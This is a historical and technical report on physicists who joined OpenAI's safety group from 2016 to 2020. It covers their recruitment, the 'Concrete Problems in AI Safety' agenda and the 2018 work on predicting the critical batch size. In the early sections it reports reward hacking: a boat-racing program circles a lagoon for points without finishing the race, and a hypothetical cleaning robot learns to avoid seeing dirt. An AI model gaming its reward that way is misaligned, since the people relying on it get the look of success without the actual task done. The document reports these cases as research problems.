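# Physicists in OpenAI's Safety and Scaling Research, 2016–2020

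## OpenAI's safety group and the terms of its experiments

Between 2016 and 2020, several physicists joined Dario Amodei's group at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco. The group worked on AI safety, which at the time mostly meant keeping AI systems from doing harmful things their designers never intended. Two of the physicists, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, led a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a language model (a program that learns to continue text) improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Developers have used such formulas ever since to plan large models before paying for them. The group's interest in physicists had a good deal to do with the kind of safety research it did.

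### OpenAI in 2016

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its backers committed $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. Amodei joined around July 2016. He had helped lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, at the Chinese company Baidu, then spent a year at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group.

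A year after he joined OpenAI, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the company had about 55 staff and that the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Most of the others worked on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder that recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in return for a board seat and a part in overseeing its safety work, gave the same description of the company's activity. The circle of people who cared about AI safety was then very small. Amodei and Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

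### Safety as an experimental subject

Writers outside machine learning, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had been warning for years about AI systems smarter than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking, but he told Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, that researchers who want to know how learning systems go wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people are already building. His own worry began with a speech recogniser that learned from American voices and did very well on them but failed badly, without warning, on British or Indian ones.

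He and five co-authors had turned this attitude into a research agenda shortly before he moved. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deal with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and they list five problems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) gives an example of each:

- Safe exploration: can a system learn about its surroundings without ever walking off a ledge?
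- Distributional shift: can an image classifier signal doubt when it meets a kind of picture it has never seen?
- Negative side effects: can a robot move an object without knocking things over, when nobody has written a penalty for each thing it might break?
- Reward hacking: can a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing few dirty surfaces learn to clean, and not to look away from the dirt?
- Scalable oversight: can a robot clean a room the way its owner would like when the owner rarely comments?

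Researchers can also study all of these questions about very advanced AI in a program that plays a video game, and Amodei wanted that overlap. He spoke to Wiblin of a "magic of empiricism", arguing that long chains of reasoning go astray unless researchers check them against reality, so they should look for a present-day version of the future problem and test that.

Amodei trained a program on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon full of targets and circled in it indefinitely without finishing the race. In another experiment, OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind tried replacing a hand-written goal with human judgement. The program started by acting at random and periodically showed a person two short video clips of its behaviour. The person picked the better clip, a second network inferred a goal that would explain the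 choices, and the program trained towards that goal before showing new clips. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a set of notes on a talk with him, the system could limit its questions to the cases where it was least certain of the answer.

Amodei said that most of his colleagues at OpenAI thought the safety issues were worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could do useful work on them so early, and some saw the human-judgement paper as ordinary machine learning. He partly conceded this last point, and said he would be content if the work turned out to be no more than that.

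The study of scale entered safety research through a related argument. In the 2017 notes, Amodei reasons that the risk depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. Safety work has time to catch up if such AI needs many new discoveries, but may have little time if it needs only "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling". Anyone who holds this view has a safety reason to measure the effects of scaling.

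### Who was in the group

By November 2017 Amodei was Team Lead for Safety Research. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) lists his team's two areas as robustness (behaving sensibly in unfamiliar conditions) and alignment (pursuing the goals people actually have). He later became vice president of research. According to Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, he set OpenAI's overall research direction in that role, led the building of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led several teams working on long-term safety.

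Danny Hernandez, a research scientist at OpenAI, described four of the company's teams in a May 2020 interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Reflection, under Christiano, studied how systems can take human feedback well. Clarity tried to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable. Another team studied safe exploration. Hernandez's own team, Foresight, which he called "mostly ex-physicists", measured AI progress, looked for regularities in how systems train, and produced the scaling laws paper.

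Whether Foresight's work counts as safety research is debatable. Hernandez himself said that better prediction puts a developer in a safer and more capable position, and that the two are hard to separate. "Safety group" is therefore best read loosely, as the OpenAI researchers around Amodei who worked on safety, including those who studied scale; no department had that name. Team membership is also unclear from the papers, since researchers in this field wrote with whoever was working on the same problem. Google Brain researchers led the 2016 agenda, and three of the six authors on the human-judgement paper worked at DeepMind.

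### How a neural network trains

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model takes in pieces of text as numbers, multiplies them by numbers of its own, adds the results, and passes them through simple functions. It repeats this through many layers, then gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The model's own numbers, called *parameters*, start out random, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

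Training adjusts a model to improve a score. Amodei told Conn that the score for a speech recogniser might be the share of words it gets wrong. For a language model the score is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69. If it was one in ten, the loss is 2.30, and if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 possibilities, the loss is about 10.8. A probability of one gives a loss of zero. Reported losses are averages over a large amount of text.

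To lower the loss, the training program works out, for every parameter, whether a tiny increase would push the loss up or down, and how steeply. This list of slopes, one per parameter, is the *gradient*. The program then moves each parameter a small step downhill:

new value = old value − (step size × slope)

It does this thousands or millions of times.

Computing the gradient over all the training data before each step would take far too long, so the program averages over a sample of examples. The number of examples in the sample is the *batch size*. A small batch takes little computation but gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. The random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch a hundred times larger is only ten times more accurate and takes a hundred times as much arithmetic. Engineers often want large batches anyway, because many machines can share one batch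 and finish the training sooner. Beyond some batch size, the extra accuracy is no longer worth the extra computation, and in 2018 McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei set out to predict that size.

*Compute* is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text: two to make the prediction and about four to compute the gradient. A model with a billion parameters that trains on ten billion pieces of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can train on. But budgets were growing fast. Koehler and colleagues report Hernandez's finding that the best systems of 2020 took about 300,000 times more compute to train than those of 2012.

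All this suits experimenters rather well, because they can set model size, amount of data and batch size exactly, change them one at a time, and measure the loss at the end.

### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Suppose someone trains the same kind of model with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute and gets the following losses. The numbers are invented.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of loss |
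|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.00 |

Each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss. This is a *power law*, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The general form is y = a·xᵏ, and here loss = 8 × compute^(−0.30). The absolute improvements shrink (4, then 2, then 1), but the ratio stays the same.

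On ordinary axes the four points make an awkward picture, since the first three crowd into the left tenth of the graph. Logarithmic axes give every multiplication by ten the same distance. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula turns it into

log y = log a + k·log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope k. In the last two columns of the table, each step of 1 to the right goes with a step of 0.30 down.

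The slope determines how much more compute a developer needs to lower the loss. Halving the loss takes ten times the compute at a slope of −0.30 and 1,024 times as much at −0.10. A straight line can also be extended, so the next point in the table should be a loss of 0.5 at 10,000 units. Hernandez said that one of the most reliable ways to forecast is to assume the line continues and have some idea of what would stop it.

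The trend must eventually stop, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero. Adding a floor of 0.5 to the invented figures gives losses of 8.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which fall by 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22 on logarithmic axes. That line bends, but so gently that an experimenter with slightly noisy measurements, or with only two or three points, could easily mistake it for a straight one. Claims about power laws are therefore stronger when the data cover more factors of ten.

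### What physics training consists of

Theoretical physicists spend much of their training learning what to leave out. A pendulum's period, for example, could depend on its length, its mass, the strength of gravity and the width of the swing. Checking units shows that mass does not matter and that, for a given swing, the period grows as the square root of the length, a power law with exponent one half. Assuming a small swing then gives a simple formula, which puts the period of a one-metre pendulum at about two seconds. Students also learn the size of the error, which is under one per cent for a swing of 20 degrees to either side. Physicists routinely make estimates to the nearest factor of ten and use models with very few variables. Some branches of physics apply these tools to huge collections of parts. Ganguli (2026) traces physics' long influence on AI partly to physicists' interest in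 how surprising large-scale behaviour emerges from many simple elements.

An experimental physicist would build the pendulum. Experimentalists are trained to use instruments and to recognize what makes their readings wrong. If a stopwatch timing is off by a fifth of a second, timing fifty swings and dividing by fifty cuts the error per swing to four thousandths of a second. The experimenter changes the pendulum's length while keeping the width of the swing fixed, repeats each measurement, and reports the uncertainty along with the result. In 2020, Foresight had two theoretical physicists and one experimentalist, Tom Henighan. Hernandez remarked that Henighan's job was closer to engineering than the theorists' jobs.

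In this report, a physicist is anyone with a doctorate or postdoctoral work in physics, and a person with only a first degree in the subject has a physics background. The label covers quite different cases. Amodei, for example, counts as a physicist, though his doctoral research was on the brain. In *Improving AI* (2023), a published conversation with Midha, he recalled studying physics as an undergraduate and then going to "grad school in neuroscience". In 2017 he had described the same years as work in biophysics, and the degree was a Princeton doctorate in physics. According to the Hertz Foundation, he worked on statistical mechanics models of neural circuits and developed new devices for recording from cells. Before joining OpenAI he also worked on neural networks at two large companies, and his habits as an experimenter may come as much from his work on speech recognition as from his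 training at Princeton.

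## How physicists were recruited, 2016–2018

On 24 May 2016, two months before Amodei joined OpenAI, Holden Karnofsky discussed how to bring physicists into AI research with Jared Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University. Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to Amodei. The notes of Karnofsky's talk with Kaplan, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), are useful because Kaplan was making predictions when there were no results to justify. Amodei later defended hiring physicists on the ground that they learn quickly, but by then he already knew how well his own physicists had done.

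### Kaplan's advice to a funder

Kaplan thought that undergraduates and new graduate students would be the most willing to move, since younger people tend to be more idealistic and more open to new ideas. However, recruiters cannot easily tell which of them are talented. Physicists who are finishing a doctorate or in a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate) have a record to judge but are less likely to want a change. Those who do want one have good reasons not to tell colleagues, and tend to keep quiet.

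Those who leave, Kaplan said, typically want a better salary than a postdoc pays, more practical work, or a job with a clearer benefit to the world. Laboratories such as Google's could already offer the higher salary. He expected that appealing to their wish to do good would work badly for AI risk, because physicists mostly did not think the subject important and did not know enough about it to follow the technical arguments, and many would not think it worth their time to learn. They had also seen plenty of subfields promoted on results that later turned out to be wrong, so a research agenda, a stack of papers and a few eminent supporters would not persuade them. They might well ask why anyone was recruiting physicists for this when there were computer scientists, and the notes contain no answer.

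One proposal was a two-day conference at which credible people would present AI safety as a career. The organisers could invite a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones, or they could first persuade some senior physicists at a separate meeting and have them speak at a later event for junior people. Kaplan did not expect established physicists to change fields, but he thought they might tell students who wanted to leave physics. Anyone interested would know whom to contact for a fellowship, scholarship, job interview or introduction. He warned that scientists very rarely hold a conference to recruit people from one field into another, and that the guests might find it odd. None of the physicists who later joined Amodei seems to have been recruited through such an event.

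Kaplan also had doubts about grants, because scientists tend to apply for money to continue their existing work. A funder who wants them to change subject therefore needs a lot of money, and he guessed that tens or hundreds of millions of dollars might be enough. His example was Jim Simons, the founder of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, who gave roughly $10 million a year to theoretical physics. Simons was offering groups of professors $2.5 million a year for four to seven years, a total of $10 million to $17.5 million per grant, to create or revive a subfield. Such a grant pays for postdocs and summer schools, and it gives young physicists the impression that the field has openings.

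Kaplan also explained how physicists find other work, which is the part of the conversation that most resembles what followed at OpenAI. He said they seldom receive unsolicited offers from other fields, although finance firms had recruited them about ten years earlier. They have no central place to look for jobs, so many rely on their peers. He thought a company that wanted physicists would probably hire graduate students or recent postdocs and then find more through their networks.

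### What Amodei asked of outsiders

OpenAI did not present physics as a qualification at first. In an August 2016 team update, it introduced Amodei by his speech recognition work, his safety paper and his time at Google Brain, and left out his physics doctorate. Filip Wolski, another newcomer in the update, came from high-frequency trading and had won international programming contests.

A year later Wiblin asked Amodei how people could get a job like his. Amodei wanted an extremely strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. He said that plenty of people in AI had the interest but that machine-learning talent was the bottleneck, so OpenAI did not lower its bar for applicants who cared about safety. The company hired heavily from doctoral programmes where its staff knew the professors, and he named Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal among the usual places to study.

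Amodei said that OpenAI had staff from neuroscience, mathematics, physics and other parts of computer science, that skills from related fields transfer fairly easily, and that people from those fields sometimes bring a useful perspective. He saw no particular reason for a young student interested in machine learning to take a doctorate in another field, but he advised people who already had one not to take a second. He said that Google wanted a doctorate for some posts but did not care much about the subject, and that OpenAI did not care much about the degree at all. His co-author Chris Olah had never been to college, though Amodei added that people without credentials have to show more ability than others.

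Amodei recommended that newcomers test themselves by choosing a recent paper that describes a neural network, coding the network from scratch, and seeing how quickly they could get it to work. A paper gives the design and the final score but leaves out many small decisions that must be right for the program to train properly. A newcomer who tries to match the score learns which of those decisions matter. Amodei said that this kind of work takes up more than half of the job, and that it was a good guide to how people would do on OpenAI's test for applicants. It requires only some programming and a graphics processor costing about $1,000. After that, he suggested an internship or Google's Brain Residency, a year of training alongside Google's researchers.

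Amodei did no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He told Wiblin that he had wanted to understand intelligence and started by studying the brain, then switched to AI because it had begun to work while he was finishing his studies. Physicists could meet his hiring requirements, as could geneticists or seventeen-year-olds with good computers.

### The Fellows programme

In 2018 OpenAI started a training program called OpenAI Fellows. The first group was already in place on 30 May, when *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) invited applications for the next. Up to six people could join in September for a six-month apprenticeship, paid at the level of a selective software internship in the San Francisco area. It was for people who wanted to do AI research but had no formal background in it.

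Each Fellow had an OpenAI researcher as a mentor. Fellows spent the first two months working through a curriculum, learning about the company's projects and writing a research proposal, and the next four carrying out the proposed research. OpenAI later released part of the curriculum as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a set of example programs, exercises and tutorials on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its score.

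Applicants had to show past projects or serious independent study, and OpenAI gave priority to those who could stay on full time. For the group that started in February 2019, OpenAI also asked for previous research experience and said that Fellows should apply their existing expertise. People with science doctorates fit this description well.

The first group included people from genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science. At the end of its six months, Hall (2018) reported in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that all six Fellows had written or contributed to papers, and that each had gone "from a machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor". She was advertising the programme, and "beginner" understates the experience of people who had already shown projects or private study. OpenAI hired "a number" of the six.

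Hall also wrote that expertise in fields such as theoretical physics and bioengineering could yield insights for AI research. When the second group of Fellows finished, OpenAI hired all six and used nearly the same sentence, with the fields changed to classical music, statistics and mathematics (OpenAI, 2019). The praise for physics therefore reflected the subjects the latest Fellows came from, and is not good evidence that OpenAI had learned to value physicists in particular.

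The programme was a general training scheme that served the whole laboratory. Schiavo and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning with several agents, generative models (which produce new images or text) and robotics as possible topics, and did not mention safety. One of these organisers, John Schulman, was an OpenAI co-founder who had helped write the 2016 safety agenda. He had studied physics at the California Institute of Technology before moving to neuroscience and then computer science, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*. His background does not show that the programme was meant to recruit physicists for safety research.

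OpenAI ran another program that summer, OpenAI Scholars, for experienced software developers new to machine learning. It received over 700 applications for eight places. One of those selected, Christine Payne, had a physics degree from Princeton, had gone on to study neuroscience and medicine at Stanford, and had then played the piano in a chamber group.

### Three routes to OpenAI

Sam McCandlish came to OpenAI from abstract theoretical physics. In a profile for a US Department of Energy fellowship, McCandlish (2012) described degrees in physics and mathematics from Brandeis University and an interest in string theory, gravity and the early universe. He had also studied active matter, perhaps the closest of his early subjects to neural networks, in which large numbers of self-propelled particles develop collective behaviour that no single particle has.

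McCandlish then took a doctorate at Stanford under Eva Silverstein. His thesis, *Depth perception in holography* (2017), concerns the proposal that a theory with gravity can be equivalent to a theory with one dimension fewer. Physicists call this holography, since a hologram stores a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface. The equivalence raises the question of how a flat description can contain depth. McCandlish worked on describing both theories in terms of extended objects, which, unlike points, can register depth.

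By December 2017 McCandlish was at Boston University, the affiliation he gave in *Modular Berry Connection* (Czech, Lamprou and colleagues, 2017). That paper, also on holography, relates quantum entanglement in a lower-dimensional theory to the lengths of curves in a curved spacetime, and contains no experiments or data. The Org's profile, *Sam McCandlish*, describes the Boston job as a postdoctoral fellowship on the Simons bootstrap collaboration.

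The collaboration had the kind of funding Kaplan had described to Karnofsky. The Simons Foundation announced the collaboration on 25 August 2016, three months after their conversation, in *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Non-Perturbative Bootstrap* (2016). Its members study quantum field theory, the mathematical language physicists use for particles, phase transitions and superconductors. Calculations in quantum field theory work well when the parts of a system interact weakly but become very hard when they interact strongly. According to the collaboration's *The Problem of Strong Coupling*, the bootstrap method starts from general principles (symmetry and quantum mechanics) and works out what they imply, which gives sharp predictions without approximations. The project was large for theorists. According to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Nonperturbative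 Bootstrap Annual Meeting 2018* (2018), it had 17 principal investigators, over 80 members attended that year's meeting, and it had recently hired a software engineer to speed up its numerical programs.

The first Fellows, including McCandlish, had started within about five months of the Boston paper. As a Fellow, McCandlish worked on predicting the useful batch size.

Kaplan was more senior and had come up through the same subject. His Harvard thesis was titled *Aspects of Holography*, and he spent the first 15 years of his career in academic theoretical physics (Hertz Foundation, *Jared Kaplan, PhD*). He was certainly close to the bootstrap collaboration. He spoke at its November 2019 meeting (Simons Foundation, *Simons Collaboration on the Nonperturbative Bootstrap Annual Meeting 2019*, 2019), and three of his four co-authors on a 2011 holography paper also spoke at its 2018 or 2019 meetings.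 Giving a talk does not prove formal membership, so it is safer to say that Kaplan and McCandlish worked in the same small community.

Kaplan was affiliated with OpenAI by December 2018, slightly earlier than the 2019 arrival date that biographies tend to give. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), published that month, lists his affiliations as both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI, and includes a note that McCandlish did his share of the work as an OpenAI Fellow. In 2017, Amodei had told Wiblin that OpenAI and DeepMind both had professors who divided their time between a university and the lab. Kaplan may well have begun on those terms, which would explain both dates. He was evidently still taking part in physics in November 2019, when he spoke to the bootstrap theorists.

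Tom Henighan, the experimentalist, came to OpenAI later, from an engineering job. The Org's *Tom Henighan* lists a first degree in engineering physics from Ohio State University, a Fulbright scholarship at Delft in the Netherlands, and doctoral research at SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, on phonon spectroscopy, which measures how the atoms in a solid vibrate. He then worked as an engineer at a company called Beehive AI before joining OpenAI's safety team in July 2019. His personal site, also titled *Tom Henighan*, gives the same sequence and describes the Beehive job as machine-learning engineering. He had therefore already changed fields when OpenAI hired him, so it did not have to retrain him.

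Physicists elsewhere in the company are harder to count. David Farhi was on the Dota team, which built a program to play the video game Dota 2 and made measurements for the 2018 batch-size paper. Johannes Otterbach was one of the first Fellows, according to OpenAI. Neither man can be counted on these records alone, because being named as an author on a paper or belonging to a mixed group of trainees doesn't prove a doctorate in physics.

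### Why these physicists came

No written OpenAI policy of preferring physicists is known from these years, so any explanation of why it hired them has to rely on a few careers and on what people said at the time.

McCandlish appears to have learned quickly, going from a paper on the geometry of spacetime in December 2017 to first authorship of a machine-learning paper in December 2018. But OpenAI had picked him as one of six people, and Hall claimed that the other five, not all of whom came from physics, progressed just as rapidly. Nobody compared physicists with equally able geneticists or mathematicians on the same curriculum. Amodei's remark about converting skills from related areas applied to all of them.

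Personal ties better explain why these particular people came. Kaplan had discussed the question with Karnofsky, who was close to Amodei, two and a half years before his name appeared on an OpenAI paper. Kaplan and Amodei had both held fellowships from the Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students in the sciences, and Kaplan and McCandlish had written theses on the same subject. All three recruits had spent time at Stanford, where Kaplan was an undergraduate and later a postdoc, although he left for Johns Hopkins in 2012, the year McCandlish enrolled. These links make an introduction plausible, but they do not show who persuaded whom. The shared affiliations may also be coincidental, since the Hertz Foundation has many fellows and Stanford is a large university close to San Francisco. McCandlish also entered through a training programme that took open applications, at least from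 its second round.

Pay was the first motive Kaplan mentioned in 2016, and OpenAI could offer it. The move also carried little risk for people who proved good at the work. Amodei told Wiblin that people with machine learning research skills could easily move into applied work, and that a colleague had just left to become head of AI at Tesla. Physicists were making similar moves to firms with no special interest in AI safety. Anand finished his doctorate under Kaplan in 2018, held a Simons Collaboration fellowship at McGill University, and then worked on speech and language models at Amazon.

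A weak academic job market is a common explanation for why physicists leave academia, and it may have influenced McCandlish, who held a temporary post. However, the collaboration he left was newly funded, and Kaplan had said that such projects give young physicists the impression of opportunity. Kaplan did not mention a shortage of permanent posts when he listed the usual reasons for leaving. A shortage cannot explain his own move, since he already had a professorship at Johns Hopkins and kept it.

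## Predicting the useful batch size, 2018

In December 2018 McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and the OpenAI team that had built the Dota program published a method for predicting the largest useful batch size. Developers can use the prediction to decide how many machines to train one model on. If a batch of 1,000 images would work nearly as well as a batch of 64,000 spread over 64 machines, 63 of those machines add little.

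By 2018 engineers had trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of 8,000 to 64,000 images. The Dota program learned from batches of over a million observations of the game, while simple Atari games worked with several thousand. Nobody could explain why these sizes differed so much or predict what size would work for a new task. Researchers tried a few sizes and kept what worked, but this was unreliable because a large batch often fails until someone finds the right *learning rate* (the step size) or raises it gradually at the start. McCandlish and colleagues point out that researchers had for years trained on both ImageNet and Atari with much smaller batches than they could have used.

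### How much one step can achieve

The derivation starts with how much a single update can lower the loss. It is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter.

Let G be the true slope of the loss and h its curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. Close to the current value, the loss looks roughly like a parabola. Moving the parameter downhill by the step size ε times the slope then changes the loss by

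−εG² + ½ε²hG²

The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the penalty for overshooting, since the ground flattens out and then rises again. The formula is a second-order expansion, which ignores finer detail in the shape of the curve.

The training program does not know G. It has an estimate from a batch of B examples, and the variance of that estimate is σ²/B, where σ² is the variance among the slopes that single examples give. In the first term, errors in the two directions cancel on average. In the second term the estimate is squared, so the errors add up, and the average of the squared estimate is G² + σ²/B. The expected change in the loss becomes

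−εG² + ½ε²h(G² + σ²/B)

Noise therefore makes overshooting worse and does nothing for the descent. A noisy estimate calls for a smaller step, and calculus gives the best one:

best ε = (1/h) / (1 + N/B), where N = σ²/G²

Putting this step back into the expression gives the main result:

progress = maximum / (1 + N/B)

The maximum is the progress the model would make if the program used the exact slope. N, the *gradient noise scale*, is a number of examples, so engineers can compare it directly with the batch size B. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress when B is far below N and adds almost nothing when B is far above N.

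A real network has thousands or millions of parameters. In the simplified version of the noise scale, σ² becomes the variance of one example's gradient added up over all parameters, and G² becomes the sum of the squared slopes:

simplified noise scale = total variance / squared length of the gradient

The exact version, tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG, gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. H is the matrix of curvatures, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. Calculating H for a large network takes a lot of computation. The two versions are equal if the loss curves equally in every direction. The authors called that assumption unrealistic but found that the results usually differed only by a small constant factor.

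The simplified noise scale takes almost no extra computation to measure when several machines share a batch. Suppose eight machines each compute a gradient from 100 examples and then average them. Noise lengthens the gradient on each machine more than it lengthens the average. If the squared length is 11 on a typical machine and 2.25 after averaging, the total variance must be 1,000 and the true squared length 1 (since 1 + 1,000/100 = 11 and 1 + 1,000/800 = 2.25). The noise scale is the ratio of the two, 1,000. Measurements vary from step to step, so the program keeps running averages of both quantities.

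### Steps against examples

Suppose that the noise scale stays at 1,000 for a whole run, and that the run would take 10,000 steps with perfect gradients. The formula then gives these figures:

| Batch size | Progress per step, as share of maximum | Steps needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 91% | 11,000 | 110 million |

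The number of steps roughly determines how long training takes, and the number of examples determines how much compute it uses. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the steps by a factor of 5.5 and nearly doubles the compute. Increasing it again to 10,000 nearly halves the steps but uses 5.5 times as much compute.

The general rule has two parts. The steps are the minimum number multiplied by (1 + N/B), and the examples are the minimum number multiplied by (1 + B/N). Here the minimum number of examples, which a run approaches with very small batches, is 10 million. When B equals N, both brackets equal 2. The run takes twice as many steps as it would with an enormous batch, because each step achieves half of what it could, and it uses twice as many examples as it would with a tiny batch. Multiplying the two excesses together gives a formula without N or B in it:

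(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (examples / minimum examples − 1) = 1

In a real run the noise scale changes as the model learns. McCandlish and his co-authors therefore defined the *critical batch size* by experiment. They trained a model at many batch sizes, fitted this curve to the results, and divided the minimum number of examples by the minimum number of steps. They predicted that the critical batch size would roughly equal the noise scale averaged over one well-tuned run. If that is right, a developer can measure the noise scale in a single run, even an incomplete one with a small batch, instead of training at many batch sizes.

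### The tests

The tests covered image classification, image generation, language modelling and games. The researchers searched for the best learning rate separately at each batch size, because the best rate rises with batch size and a large batch looks worse than it is if the rate isn't tuned. They then set a series of goals, such as error rates from 20% down to 0.4% for a program that reads house numbers. For each goal and batch size, they took the run that reached the goal fastest and counted its steps and examples. The predicted curve fitted most of these results very well, with some noise and a few departures at small batch sizes in the Atari games.

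The table compares the critical batch sizes with the simplified noise scales, both averaged over training. The last column is the noise scale divided by the critical batch size. Sizes are counted in images, pieces of text or game observations.

| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
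| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder, which adds randomness | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Language model | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven Atari games | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 | above 1 |
| Dota, one against one | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota, five against five | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 | not tested |

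Among the tasks with a measured critical batch size, that size varies by a factor of 75,000, and the noise scale broadly varies with it. This is an impressive result for a quantity that can be measured in a single training run. The agreement holds only to about an order of magnitude, as the paper acknowledges, and is worse for some tasks. The noise scale is eight times too high for house numbers and twenty times too low for the two autoencoders. For one-against-one Dota, it suggests a batch size of 300,000, while the experiments supported 3 million. The paper offers no explanation for these differences.

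They gave the full range of critical sizes as 20, for the autoencoder, to over 10 million, for five-against-five Dota, which differs slightly from their table. The top figure was assumed rather than measured. They lacked the resources for the full set of five-against-five runs, so they used the Dota team's own batch size as a lower bound, assuming it was not already wastefully large. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's later account of the project, provides a partial check. Bigger batches sped up training, but by less than in proportion to the extra resources. The comparison stopped at a skill rating of 175, while the finished program went above 250, so the effect remained uncertain for most of the training.

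Two patterns in the measurements mattered for later work. First, the noise scale grew during training, usually by a factor of ten or more. For ImageNet it went from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase. *How AI training scales* (2018), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, gives the intuition that a network learning edges and textures finds them in almost any handful of photographs, while one learning about cats and dogs can take in many more photographs before they become repetitive. Second, model size had little direct effect on the noise scale. Language models of three sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss, and the larger ones ended with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

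OpenAI concluded from these patterns that harder tasks and more capable models would tolerate even larger batches. Developers could then keep putting more compute into each model, and by the company's count the compute in the largest training runs was already doubling every 3.5 months. The post presents this as a reason to hurry with safety research. Any developer could also use the result to train faster, so it could serve both safety and faster AI development, as Hernandez later saw with Foresight's forecasting work.

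### Weak points and earlier work

The paper describes its derivation as resting on "many unfounded assumptions". The derivation considers only the next step, and the best choice for one step may be poor for a whole run. The researchers saw this when they tried nearly noise-free training with the best possible step each time. The loss fell quickly at first, then progress almost stopped. Ordinary training tended to settle into steps about twice as long as the locally best one, with the parameters swinging back and forth across the steepest directions. The formula therefore does not accurately describe the progress of a real step, but the researchers argued that it still predicts the *relative* speed of training at different batch sizes.

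The simplified noise scale also ignores differences in curvature, and it comes out too high if the learning rate is too low. The parabola is only an approximation. The theory concerns the loss on the training data, so it cannot show whether large batches make a model perform worse on new data. Some researchers had reported that they do, but another group working at the same time found no such effect after tuning the settings properly.

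Statisticians use a similar ratio to decide how large a sample they need, and several groups had already proposed using the ratio itself to set batch sizes in machine learning. The earliest proposal that McCandlish and his co-authors cite is from 2012. Smith and Le (2017), at Google Brain, had shown that for a fixed learning rate there is a batch size that gives the best accuracy on new data, and had argued that the noise from small batches helps training. They expected the best batch size to depend on the size of the dataset, but the OpenAI experiments did not confirm this. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei claimed as their own contributions a simple link between the ratio and training speed, systematic measurements on many tasks, and an optimal schedule for changing the batch size during a run.

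### Physics and engineering in the result

The clearest borrowing from physics is the "temperature" of training. The analogy treats the loss as potential energy and the model as a particle that noise keeps jostling. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch jostles it more, so for small batches the temperature is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the loss is parabolic, the parameters end up distributed in a bell curve around the minimum, like a particle in a well at a fixed temperature. At higher temperatures, the particle spends more time high on the walls, where the slope is steep. Since the noise scale has the squared slope in its denominator, it should be inversely proportional to the temperature.

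The researchers tested this by lowering the temperature by a factor of 16 for a short stretch of training, by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. Each time, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16 and returned to about its old value when they restored the settings. This held for the house-number classifier and for a language model, even though the language model used a different training method from the one in the theory. Because the noise scale depends on the temperature, a noise scale measured in a badly tuned run is useless.

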